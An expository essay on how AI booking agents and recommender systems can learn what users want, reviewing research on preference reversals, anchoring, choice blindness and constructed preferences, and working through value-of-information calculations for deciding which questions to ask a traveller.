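# Learning what people want when they do not know it themselves: the cost of asking, the influence of recommendations, and acting on a user's behalf

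## What a system must know before it can choose for someone

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants so that someone or something else can choose well for them. Estate agents, doctors and financial advisers do it by talking to their clients. Software now does it too, when it ranks films, fills a shopping page or buys a ticket. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the problem, often under different names, and they disagree about whether a person's wants exist before anyone asks about them.

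Suppose a traveller types an instruction to an AI system, "Book me a cheap flight to Washington on Thursday." The search finds two reasonable itineraries, a cheap one with a very long layover and a direct one that costs more. The system has to pick, but the instruction doesn't specify how many hours in an airport the saving is worth. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives nearly the same example, with a traveller leaving Melbourne, and adds that the cheaper ticket may be non-refundable, which would make the mistake permanent. The software in that example has no aims of its own, and the problem arises because the traveller left something out of the instruction.

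The traveller is the user, the person for whom the software works. The software is an agent, an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as searching, booking or negotiating, as well as answering questions. A recommender system only picks and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The traveller can scroll past a wrong flight that a recommender puts at the top of the page, but will already have a ticket if an agent books the wrong one.

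Booking.com's Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight in a demonstration, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user first approved the itinerary and price, and the payment goes through only if the purchase matches that approval. This check stops an agent from buying something else, but it doesn't help a traveller who approved a layover without noticing how long it was. The day before the announcement, United banned agents from making bookings, citing security and federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

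The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one option above another. The traveller prefers the layover on price alone and the direct flight on hours alone. Philosophers call these partial preferences, and the ranking with everything counted a total preference. The agent needs the total preference, but the instruction contains only a fragment of a partial one. People also mostly care about what an option does for them. In the encyclopedia's example, whether a batch of wood is better than a crate of bricks depends on whether the person wants a fire or a shelter. Similarly, a layover is a wasted day to someone with a meeting, but a free afternoon in a new city to someone without one.

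Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a user, judged by the user's own preferences. Suppose for simplicity that only fare and travel time matter, and that they trade off at a constant rate. Say the direct flight costs *c* more and saves *h* hours, and let *v* be the most this traveller would pay to save one hour. The direct flight then has the higher utility exactly when *v* × *h* > *c*. The agent can read *c* and *h* from the search results. The main difficulty is learning *v*, which isn't listed there and which the traveller may never have worked out.

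A stated preference is what a user says they want in a survey answer, a rating or a written instruction, such as a traveller's request for a "cheap" flight. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the user's choices or behaviour, such as the flights the traveller booked last year. Elicitation means finding out what a user wants through questions, comparisons or examples.

### Four claims that travel together

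People who say that users do not know what they want are often arguing that software should not simply do what users say. That argument combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others were false, and an agent would have to act differently depending on which were true.

One difficulty is that people's answers are unreliable. Standard utility theory assumes that a person's preferences don't depend on how the options are described or on the method of asking. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews a large body of evidence against both assumptions. If Slovic is right, the price a traveller names for skipping a layover may not match the ticket the same traveller picks from a pair, and the agent should treat either response as a measurement with an error in it. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) lists random error from confusing the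 respondent, systematic error from hinting at a correct answer, and judgments more extreme than the person's real view. The kind of error matters because asking again helps with confusion but not with a leading question, which biases the answer the same way each time.

Even if people's answers were perfectly reliable, collecting enough of them could take too much time and effort. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the example of ranking everything on Netflix, which is impractical even for someone who has such a ranking in their head. A catalogue of 1,000 films contains 499,500 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method, which skips pairs by assuming that the answers are consistent, needs more than 8,000 comparisons. Preferences are much easier to learn for some decisions than for others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that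 a home seller mainly trades price against speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

If asking burdens the user, an agent should ask only questions whose answers could change its decision. The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. When the saving is so large that the layover is the better choice for every plausible *v*, a question about *v* has no value, so the agent should not ask it.

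The third part of the argument is that observing people's behaviour cannot fully replace asking them what they want. Suppose the traveller's record shows three long layovers in a row. An employer may have capped the fare, the direct flights may have sold out, or the traveller may have misread the arrival time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general objection that a choice depends on what a person believes as well as what they prefer, and sometimes on what else is on offer. Its example is a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. An agent can still use the record, but it needs some model of what the traveller knew and what else they could have chosen.

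Ellis and Huang point out that reasoning alone cannot settle whether written instructions or observed choices are the better guide to what a person wants. A written instruction can in principle be as precise as its author likes, while a handful of choices is compatible with many different preferences. But people may be bad at writing down what their choices would show.

The last part is that systems change the preferences they learn from, and it seems to me the most awkward of the four.

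A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what a system showed or told them. If an agent always lists flights with layovers first, its user may get used to layovers, and the agent may then record a preference for them. Even a plain questionnaire can have a similar effect. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the forms that automated investment advisers give new clients. These forms collect information about risk tolerance, but their sliders and default allocations also signal to clients what kind of investor they are.

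If such shifts are common, accurate prediction is no longer good evidence that software serves its user well, because software can also predict better by making the user more predictable. A designer would then need to estimate what the user would have wanted without the software's influence, and to decide which influences are acceptable. A ban on all influence would be too strict. Telling the traveller that the layover requires a transit visa may well change what they want, and few travellers would object.

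### Four ways of not knowing

All four claims could be true of a traveller who knows exactly what they want. They might still misread a question, get tired by the tenth one, or spend years taking flights they dislike because of an employer's budget. "Users do not know what they want" is a separate claim, and it has at least four meanings.

Often the traveller knows what they want but cannot put it into words, or does not think to. If shown both itineraries, they pick the direct one at once. Shahidi and colleagues call this a limit of articulation and distinguish it from cases where the user was clear and the agent misunderstood. The remedy is to offer concrete options or infer the preference from choices, because a longer instruction would require the traveller to put even more into words.

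Another traveller would take the cheap fare, but only because they do not know that it excludes a suitcase and allows no refund. They need an explanation. Their past choices are little help if they made them without knowing such facts, and asking them what they want may not help either. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. They cannot say what depth they want. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, a runner learns that shoes can have carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a pair, and then realises they want them. A person's informed preference is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them.

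A third traveller has the facts and can describe both options well, but keeps changing their mind. They want the direct flight when they are tired on Sunday night and the cheap one after checking their bank balance on Monday, and they are sincere both times. More explanation will not help much, but time might. The agent can hold the fare and ask again later, or buy a ticket that the traveller can cancel. It can also ask whether the traveller would rather go with the choice they made when tired or the one they made after checking their balance.

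Some travellers have never had to weigh money against hours in an airport, so they do not yet have a value of *v* that a good question could reveal. *Knowing What You Want* describes the opposite assumption as an "article of faith" among researchers, who take it that people hold reasonably well-defined views which careful questioning can draw out. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, and that people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. A preference that someone forms while being asked, or while choosing, is a constructed preference. Slovic illustrates this with a borrowed joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

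For this traveller, the agent's job is closer to helping form a preference than to measuring one. It can explain the advantages of each flight and let the traveller form a view, or it can choose by a sensible default and say that it did. It should avoid pressing for a figure, because the traveller will probably supply one, and the agent will then treat an answer produced by its own question as a preference the traveller already had.

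The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Reflection or information would close the first kind in exactly one way, and could close the second in several ways. The third cannot be closed, because the person has no common basis for comparing the things at stake. A traveller who lacks only facts or words has the first kind of gap, while one with no *v* may have the second or third. For example, if only the more expensive flight arrives before a parent's funeral, the traveller may have no rate of exchange between money and attending.

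These travellers look alike to the agent, because each has sent an instruction that leaves the case open. The agent can use rough tests to tell some of them apart. A quick, firm choice between two concrete itineraries suggests that the traveller had a preference but hadn't put it into words, and a choice that changes after the traveller learns the refund rules suggests missing facts. Wavering is harder to distinguish from having no preference, because both produce answers that differ from one day to the next. The same traveller may also be firm about the budget, ignorant of the baggage rules and undecided about the layover, so an agent probably has to diagnose each feature of the trip separately.

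### From purchases to prompts

Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, and preference as something that followed from it. Doubts about measuring pleasure had weakened that view by the 1930s, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Revealed preference spread widely, though most economists still defined preference as something in the mind. Decision analysis, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa did much to systematise in the 1970s, returned to asking people what they value. The analyst splits a decision into attributes, asks the client to score each option on each attribute, and adds up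 the weighted scores: *U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ and so on. Simple addition requires strong assumptions of independence, for instance that a traveller's feelings about a longer journey do not depend on the fare. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1993) later proposed using the same tools to help people build values they did not yet have.

Recommender systems moved from asking people what they like towards watching what they do. Many early systems relied on ratings, but by 2008, as Gamba and colleagues recount, researchers had made the case for behavioural signals, which are more plentiful and reflect what people do. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time. One explanation is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails; another is that longer sessions sell more advertising. They may both be true. Other platforms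 also began to rank by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Whether watch time tracks satisfaction is still in dispute. Agents that take instructions in ordinary language have brought back stated preferences. Shahidi and colleagues contrast them with conventional recommenders, which accept fixed kinds of input and work within one domain. Netflix's system, for example, cannot suggest a savings account, whatever a person's viewing might imply about their finances. An agent can take almost any request, but no user can spell out every case it will meet.

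## Asking people what they want, and why the answers move

An agent can ask the user when its instructions don't cover a case. If it is choosing between two itineraries, it could ask how much more the traveller would pay to skip the layover, or it could show both tickets and let the traveller pick. If the traveller has a settled value *v* for an hour, both methods should recover it, apart from careless errors. Psychologists tested that assumption with gambles because an experimenter can state a gamble's odds and payoffs completely, which rules out missing facts as the explanation for an odd answer.

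### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. Participants first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

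Someone who would rather play the safe bet than the long shot should ask at least as much for it. But in 42.5% of all responses in the first experiment, a student chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot, which psychologists call a preference reversal. The opposite happened in 3.1%. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. On average, students rated the strength of their preference at about 3 on a four-point scale, whether or not they later contradicted it, so they didn't regard the choices as toss-ups.

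Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone could do. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and let choices and prices each misreport the true preference at some fixed rate of their own. Write *a* for the share of responses in which the safe bet wins both ways and *d* for the share in which the long shot does. Let *b* and *c* be the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

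*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability. In three experiments it was between about 0.27 and 0.32, so no error rates fit the data. The model comes closest at *p* = 0.5, but that would require both kinds of reversal to be equally common, and their observed rates were far apart.

They argue that how the question is asked changes which features of a bet affect the answer. People naming a price start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this fairly directly. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, but the difference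 in losses had no effect on the prices they named. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices (a correlation of −0.03). People in that experiment named buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices, and the predicted reversals were less frequent but still occurred.

The third experiment used real money and long instructions, and its 14 students answered everything three times. The experimenter spun a roulette wheel to get an offer for a bet. If the offer matched or beat the student's price, the student sold the bet at the offer; otherwise the student played it. This rule, which economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, rewards honest pricing because students who ask too much can miss a good sale, and those who ask too little may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to them. Eleven students still reversed their preferences at least once.

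A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how persistent such a contradiction can be. A student chose the safe bet on all three occasions and priced it at 400 points every time. He priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. On his last figures, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he likes better, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. The experimenter interviewed 11 students in the paid experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

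Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, took the result as a threat to their field. The experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott designed controls for rival explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and students' suspicion of psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of the choices reversed under flat pay and 70% when the outcome affected earnings. Real stakes clearly did not eliminate reversals. The rise doesn't quite show that money makes people less consistent, though, because the percentages cover only people who chose the safe bet, and fewer did so when earnings depended on the outcome. Collins and James (2015) likewise describe the phenomenon as robust to Grether and Plott's variations.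 Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that it extended beyond students to patrons of a Las Vegas casino, for losing bets as well as winning ones.

Choosing a flight involves little or no gambling, but a question that asks for an answer in dollars may still draw attention to the fare, while showing two tickets side by side lets the traveller compare travel times directly. An agent that estimates *v* in only one of these ways cannot determine how much of its estimate came from the question.

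### Numbers that should not matter

Preference reversals leave open the possibility that each question format, taken alone, measures something stable. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec challenged that possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their US social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that some answers would lead to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Across the products, the correlation between digits and offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the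 better wine above the ordinary one.

An anchor is an irrelevant number that pulls later answers towards it. Ariely and his coauthors suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. Suppose someone would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and happens to accept it at $25. They will then value a better wine at more than $25, and keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. The resulting prices look as orderly as if they came from a fixed preference, although chance set their overall level.

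An obvious objection is that a student may not know what a good keyboard costs. So in the next experiment, 132 participants priced an unpleasant noise they had just heard. Those who first considered hearing it again for 10 cents then demanded 40 cents on average, while those who first considered 50 cents demanded 60. People in every group demanded more for longer noises, though not in proportion: the average was about 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. In a further experiment, people were given three anchors in succession, and the first influenced their final price more than the most recent one did.

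Other researchers have had trouble finding effects of this size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), ran a similar procedure in a laboratory with computer-generated numbers. (WTP and WTA are willingness to pay and willingness to accept, or buying and selling prices.) Among 79 students naming selling prices for six products, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only the one for the financial calculator was significant. When a second group named buying prices, the effect for the calculator was reversed. The team found no anchoring for simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

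Maniadis and his coauthors also explain why a striking first result deserves caution. If one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and experiments detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, then only 64% of significant results are correct (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045)).

The null results in the replications are compatible with a small real effect, because an experiment with 79 people has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Fudenberg and colleagues themselves think that anchoring is real but small. They note that in their first experiment, the group with the highest numbers asked more for all six products than the group with the lowest, even where the difference was not statistically significant.

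The best summary, *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), combined 53 studies from 24 articles and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.34. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in prices associated with the anchor, about 7%. Maniadis contributed to all three of these reassessments, but several separate teams also reported small effects or none. The studies differ widely, in ways that matter for software. Openly random anchors had an average correlation of 0.21, while anchors with some relevance to the product, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid, averaged 0.42. The default amount on a payment page is a relevant anchor, and so, probably, is a predicted rating displayed beside the box where a user enters their own.

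Some of that larger effect may be sensible inference, because a shopper can learn from what other people paid. If the price a user names follows a relevant number, a designer can't assume that the user has no preference. The user may care about quality and treat the number as evidence of it. Even the social security digits may have seemed informative to some people. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a third of participants thought the digits were informative.

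### Noise, and reasons for choices nobody made

People can also give different answers to the same question. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had 118 people rate 100 films on a five-star scale three times, with at least a day between the first two rounds and at least 15 days before the third. The typical difference between a person's two ratings of the same film, measured as a root mean square, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars. The system that won the Netflix Prize in the same period predicted ratings with an error of about 0.86 stars.

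Those figures don't mean that the winning system had nearly reached the limit, because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both. If the errors are independent and equally large, the noise in one rating is the difference divided by √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. A system that predicted a user's average rating of every film exactly would still miss single ratings by that much. Tuning a recommender to push its error below that level means fitting it to its users' moods.

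People's answers also depend on which other options they see. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who saw both preferred the second, but people who saw only one rated the first more highly, presumably because 1,000 jobs is hard to judge alone. A 2025 talk at the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, reported a replication, with 403 participants, of the related finding that people who judge options separately sometimes rate the one that offers less as better. The effect held up in all three repeated studies, though in one it shrank from 0.74 standard deviations to 0.32. Support was weaker for the unsurprising half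 of the claim, that people who see both options prefer the one that offers more.

Other effects of this sort look less secure. Psychologists have long reported that people may answer differently when asked which option to choose than when asked which to reject. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) discusses a very close replication that failed to reproduce some of the original results. Shafir ran the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral party. A designer would be wise to test a format effect on their own product before relying on it.

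Asking a user to explain a doubtful answer may not settle the doubt, because people can give reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch at once on about 13% of these trials, and on about a quarter when later reports are included. On the other trials, they gave reasons, some of which mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

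An agent often asks about details that matter about as little as which of two strangers is more attractive. A user can give a fluent reason for a seat or hotel they never picked, so a reason given after a choice is weak confirmation of it. People are less likely to defend a choice they didn't make when the consequences are large, as with a flight to the wrong city.

### Whether there was a preference to find

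Slovic takes such results to mean that people often work out their preferences while answering. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, explain that people have limited attention, so they do this by picking a shortcut to suit the task. A hurried traveller may rule out every fare above $300 without considering anything else. When less rushed, the same traveller may weigh travel time against price. Which shortcut people use depends on how much they care about being accurate, saving effort, avoiding a painful trade-off and having a choice they can justify. The format of a question affects all four, so it can change the answer without changing the person's deeper values.

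Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) propose a more specific mechanism in *Aspects of Endowment*. According to their query theory, people value a thing by searching their memory with a series of questions, and whatever they recall first makes the rest harder to recall. The theory would explain why people demand more to give up a mug than others would accept in place of one. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, and people without one think first of reasons to take the money. When the researchers had participants list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared. This is good evidence that order causes some of the gap, because the experimenters changed only the order. An agent that opens with "Would you mind a layover if it saved you $180?" has probably already led the user to think of the saving first.

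After failing to eliminate preference reversals, Plott (1996) tried to reconcile them with stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have such preferences but must find them through practice, incentives and feedback. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and later ones come closer to what they want. On this view, laboratory experiments record people's answers before they have discovered their preferences.

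Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), provide his best evidence. They moved the bets into markets, including an auction, and let people bid repeatedly with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds of the auction, bids generally agreed with choices. Practice alone can't explain this, since the casino patrons had presumably gambled before and the people pricing noises had nine attempts. The auction also told people what others had bid, and Ariely and colleagues point out that the bidders adjusted their bids to the market price. They may have learned what they wanted or copied one another.

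The two explanations predict different results when groups start from different anchors. If people are discovering preferences, the groups should end up near the same prices, but if they are copying, each group should settle at its own. Ariely's team ran this test with 53 students, who bid in small groups for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Bids within a group drew closer together over nine rounds, but groups with different anchors did not converge. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the groups that started with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in those that started with a dollar. This favours construction, at least for a good that nobody had priced before. I would put more weight on the result if there had been more than eight groups and if the effect of anchors on prices for noises had replicated better.

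Itamar Simonson makes a different objection in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He argues that people have inherent preferences, meaning dispositions to like or dislike things, even things they have never tried. For example, a person may sleep badly on soft pillows without having an opinion about firmness. He also argues that experiments on preference construction concentrate on close choices and unfamiliar scales, where such dispositions have little chance to show. The students' near-unanimous ranking of keyboard over trackball fits his view well.

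In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in effect reply with a case where the question influenced even whether people treated an experience as good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group offered more money for longer readings, while the second demanded more money for them. Nobody in the noise experiments offered to pay for the noise. Simonson could answer that a professor's poetry reading is unusually ambiguous entertainment, and that hearing a few minutes of it would have shown most people whether they liked it.

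The experiments seem to me to fit construction best when people have to convert one kind of good into another, and inherent preference best when they only have to react to something or rank similar things. Evidence from repeated markets supports discovery, though it is hard to separate from imitation there. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchors did not change the prices people put on lotteries because people are used to risk. But familiarity does not make answers fully stable, since lotteries are also where preference reversals are best established. People's answers can be unaffected by an arbitrary number and still depend on whether they are asked to name a price or make a choice.

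### Checking an answer before acting on it

A designer can find out how far to trust a particular answer without settling that argument. The easiest check is to ask again later. Suppose the traveller says one week that an hour is worth $20, and the next week says $24. The gap is a rough measure of noise, and averaging several such answers reduces it. The traveller shouldn't see the earlier answer when asked again, because people try to be consistent. As Ariely and colleagues observe, someone who remembered every past choice and valued consistency would never contradict themselves, whether or not those choices reflected a real preference.

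Repeating a question won't reveal a bias that comes from the question itself. Lichtenstein's student gave the same price for the safe bet three times and made the same choice contradicting that price each time. So the agent should also ask in another format, for instance by offering pairs of itineraries and working out which *v* would explain the choices. Even if those choices implied $35 an hour, more questions about price would only make the agent surer of a figure near $22.

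How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. A direct flight that costs $180 more and saves six hours is worth buying if the traveller values an hour at more than $30. Their stated prices favour the layover, and their picks favour the direct flight. Averaging the two to about $28 would hide the conflict and lead the agent to book the layover by a narrow margin. It would be better to show the traveller both tickets, with fares, hours and refund rules, and say that their earlier answers conflicted. If the direct flight cost only $60 more, the threshold would be $10 an hour. Every answer is above that, so the agent could book the direct flight without asking again. Written instructions can also disagree with choices.

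To measure how much a starting number affects answers, a designer has to assign different numbers to different users at random, because the first number a person sees can keep affecting their later answers. The effect can be expressed as the change in the average answer divided by the change in the starting number. In the noise experiment, raising the anchor by 40 cents raised the price by about 20 cents, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio near zero means the number had little effect, while a ratio near one means the answers moved almost as much as the number did. If the true correlation between the starting number and the answers is around 0.2, a designer needs roughly 200 users to have a good chance of detecting it. If the ratio is large, the designer should remove the number from the form or treat the answers as measuring only the form's effect.

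Rankings of similar things tend to pass these checks when one is clearly better. Strong opinions do too. In the film study, people repeated their extreme ratings more reliably than their middling ones. The direction of a trade-off is also usually reliable, since people in every group wanted more money for a longer noise. Ariely's team also had 90 students rank a five-minute noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone bad. Students with high social security digits had just demanded an average of $5.76 to hear the noise, and those with low digits $3.55, but the digits did not affect where they ranked the noise.

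People's rankings are less dependable when each option is better on a different feature, as when one bet is more likely to win and the other has a larger prize. The prices they put on unfamiliar things, their lukewarm ratings, and their judgments of an option seen alone are even less dependable. An agent can fairly safely assume that a traveller prefers a two-hour layover to a nine-hour one at the same fare. It should be much more cautious about assuming that saving those seven hours is worth $180 to the traveller because they once entered that figure.

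## Choosing which questions are worth the user's time

An agent can check a doubtful answer by asking again on another day or in another format. But each check takes some of the user's time, and users have far more preferences than anyone could check.

A list of *n* options contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. No sorting method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than log₂(*n*!) comparisons, because each answer at best halves the number of rankings still possible. For 50 options, that means 1,225 pairs, or at least 215 well-chosen comparisons, which take about 18 minutes at five seconds each.

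An option with *m* yes-or-no features comes in 2^*m* versions, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods, since a bidder may value every bundle differently. Scoring each feature separately, as decision analysts do, takes only *m* answers, but if every pair of twenty features can interact, the agent needs another 190 numbers, one for each pair. In practice, it has to assume most preferences instead of asking about them.

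### How soon people stop answering

*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which 781 people ranked 50 paid online tasks that started in random order. Fully sorting 50 items takes a minimum of about 39 moves on average, but the submitted lists could be reached from the starting order in only about 19. Most people pulled their favourites to the top and left the middle of the list roughly as they found it. Teams of MBA students had more at stake when they ranked 31 company projects, one of which would occupy them for a semester. They sorted their lists more fully, but still not completely.

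People may stop sorting early because they are indifferent rather than tired. Someone who likes 20 tasks equally has no reason to sort them, and counting moves can't distinguish indifference from fatigue. The middle of the list also rarely mattered. In a simulated market where people took turns choosing tasks, more than 90% of the matches came from people's top 15. Participants may have sensibly skipped comparisons that were unlikely to affect what they got.

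People seem to tolerate fewer questions when they came to do something else. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) report in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* that users mostly skip or ignore websites' personalisation questionnaires and settings pages. The researchers also asked 23 people at a large software company whether they would put in effort to help a site learn their preferences faster. The average answer was a lukewarm 3.31 out of 5, even though saying yes committed them to nothing. Neither study gives a number of questions after which people quit, and one number is unlikely to fit every case. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, points out that people making a single important decision will spend longer answering than people who want a steady supply of films or songs.

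*Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost* (Le, Tabakhi and colleagues, 2018) calculates this annoyance with a formula from earlier work by Fleming. Each question adds some bother, less if it is yes-or-no than if it is open-ended. Recent questions count for more than old ones, and the total depends on how willing the user is to be interrupted. With the paper's example settings, three questions in a row produce about 2.3 units of bother for the most willing user and about 13.6 for the least willing, of which 10 come from being interrupted at all. Going from three questions to ten adds 1.4 units for the willing user and 17 for the unwilling one. Fleming designed the formula to produce this pattern, so the figures are assumptions about annoyance, not measurements of it. Under these assumptions, an agent should often ask an unwilling user nothing, because most of the bother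 of a short interview comes with the first question.

Le and colleagues also ask fewer questions by using similarities between preferences. Their system, which schedules devices in a home, asks the user about some devices and hours, then estimates the remaining preferences from the pattern in the answers. For example, a person who wants one living-room light on at six probably wants the other on too.

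### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists have had a way to price information since the 1960s. Suppose the agent gives each possible kind of user θ a probability *b*(θ), and that option *a* has utility *U*(θ, *a*) for that user. If it chooses now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

Each possible answer *y* to a question would change the probabilities to some new set *b*ᵧ, and the agent would then choose the best option under those. The value of the question is the average result after the answer, minus the result of choosing now:

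value = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*).

The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost to the user.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the traveller who asked for a cheap flight to Washington is a money-saver, who values the cheap flight at 100 and the direct one at 60. Otherwise the traveller is a time-saver, who values the cheap flight at 20 and the direct one at 90. If the agent doesn't ask, the cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and the direct flight has 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72. The agent should then book the direct flight, even though the traveller is probably a money-saver, because a time-saver would hate the layover so much.

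If the traveller could say with certainty which kind of person they were, the agent would always book the right flight and expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, so the question is worth 24. But people's answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose both kinds of traveller answer correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the traveller claims to be a money-saver is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, of which 0.48 comes from real money-savers. After hearing that answer, the agent should raise its probability of a money-saver from 0.6 to about 0.86 and book the cheap flight. After the other answer, it should book the direct one. The average result is 85.6, so the question is worth 13.6.

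For this pair of flights, an answer that is right with probability *r* is worth 52*r* − 28, if that figure is positive. The table assumes that asking costs the traveller 5.

| Chance the answer is right | Value of the question | Value after a cost of 5 | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 13.6 | 8.6 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 3.2 | −1.8 | 1.56 |
| 53% | 0 | −5 | no gain |

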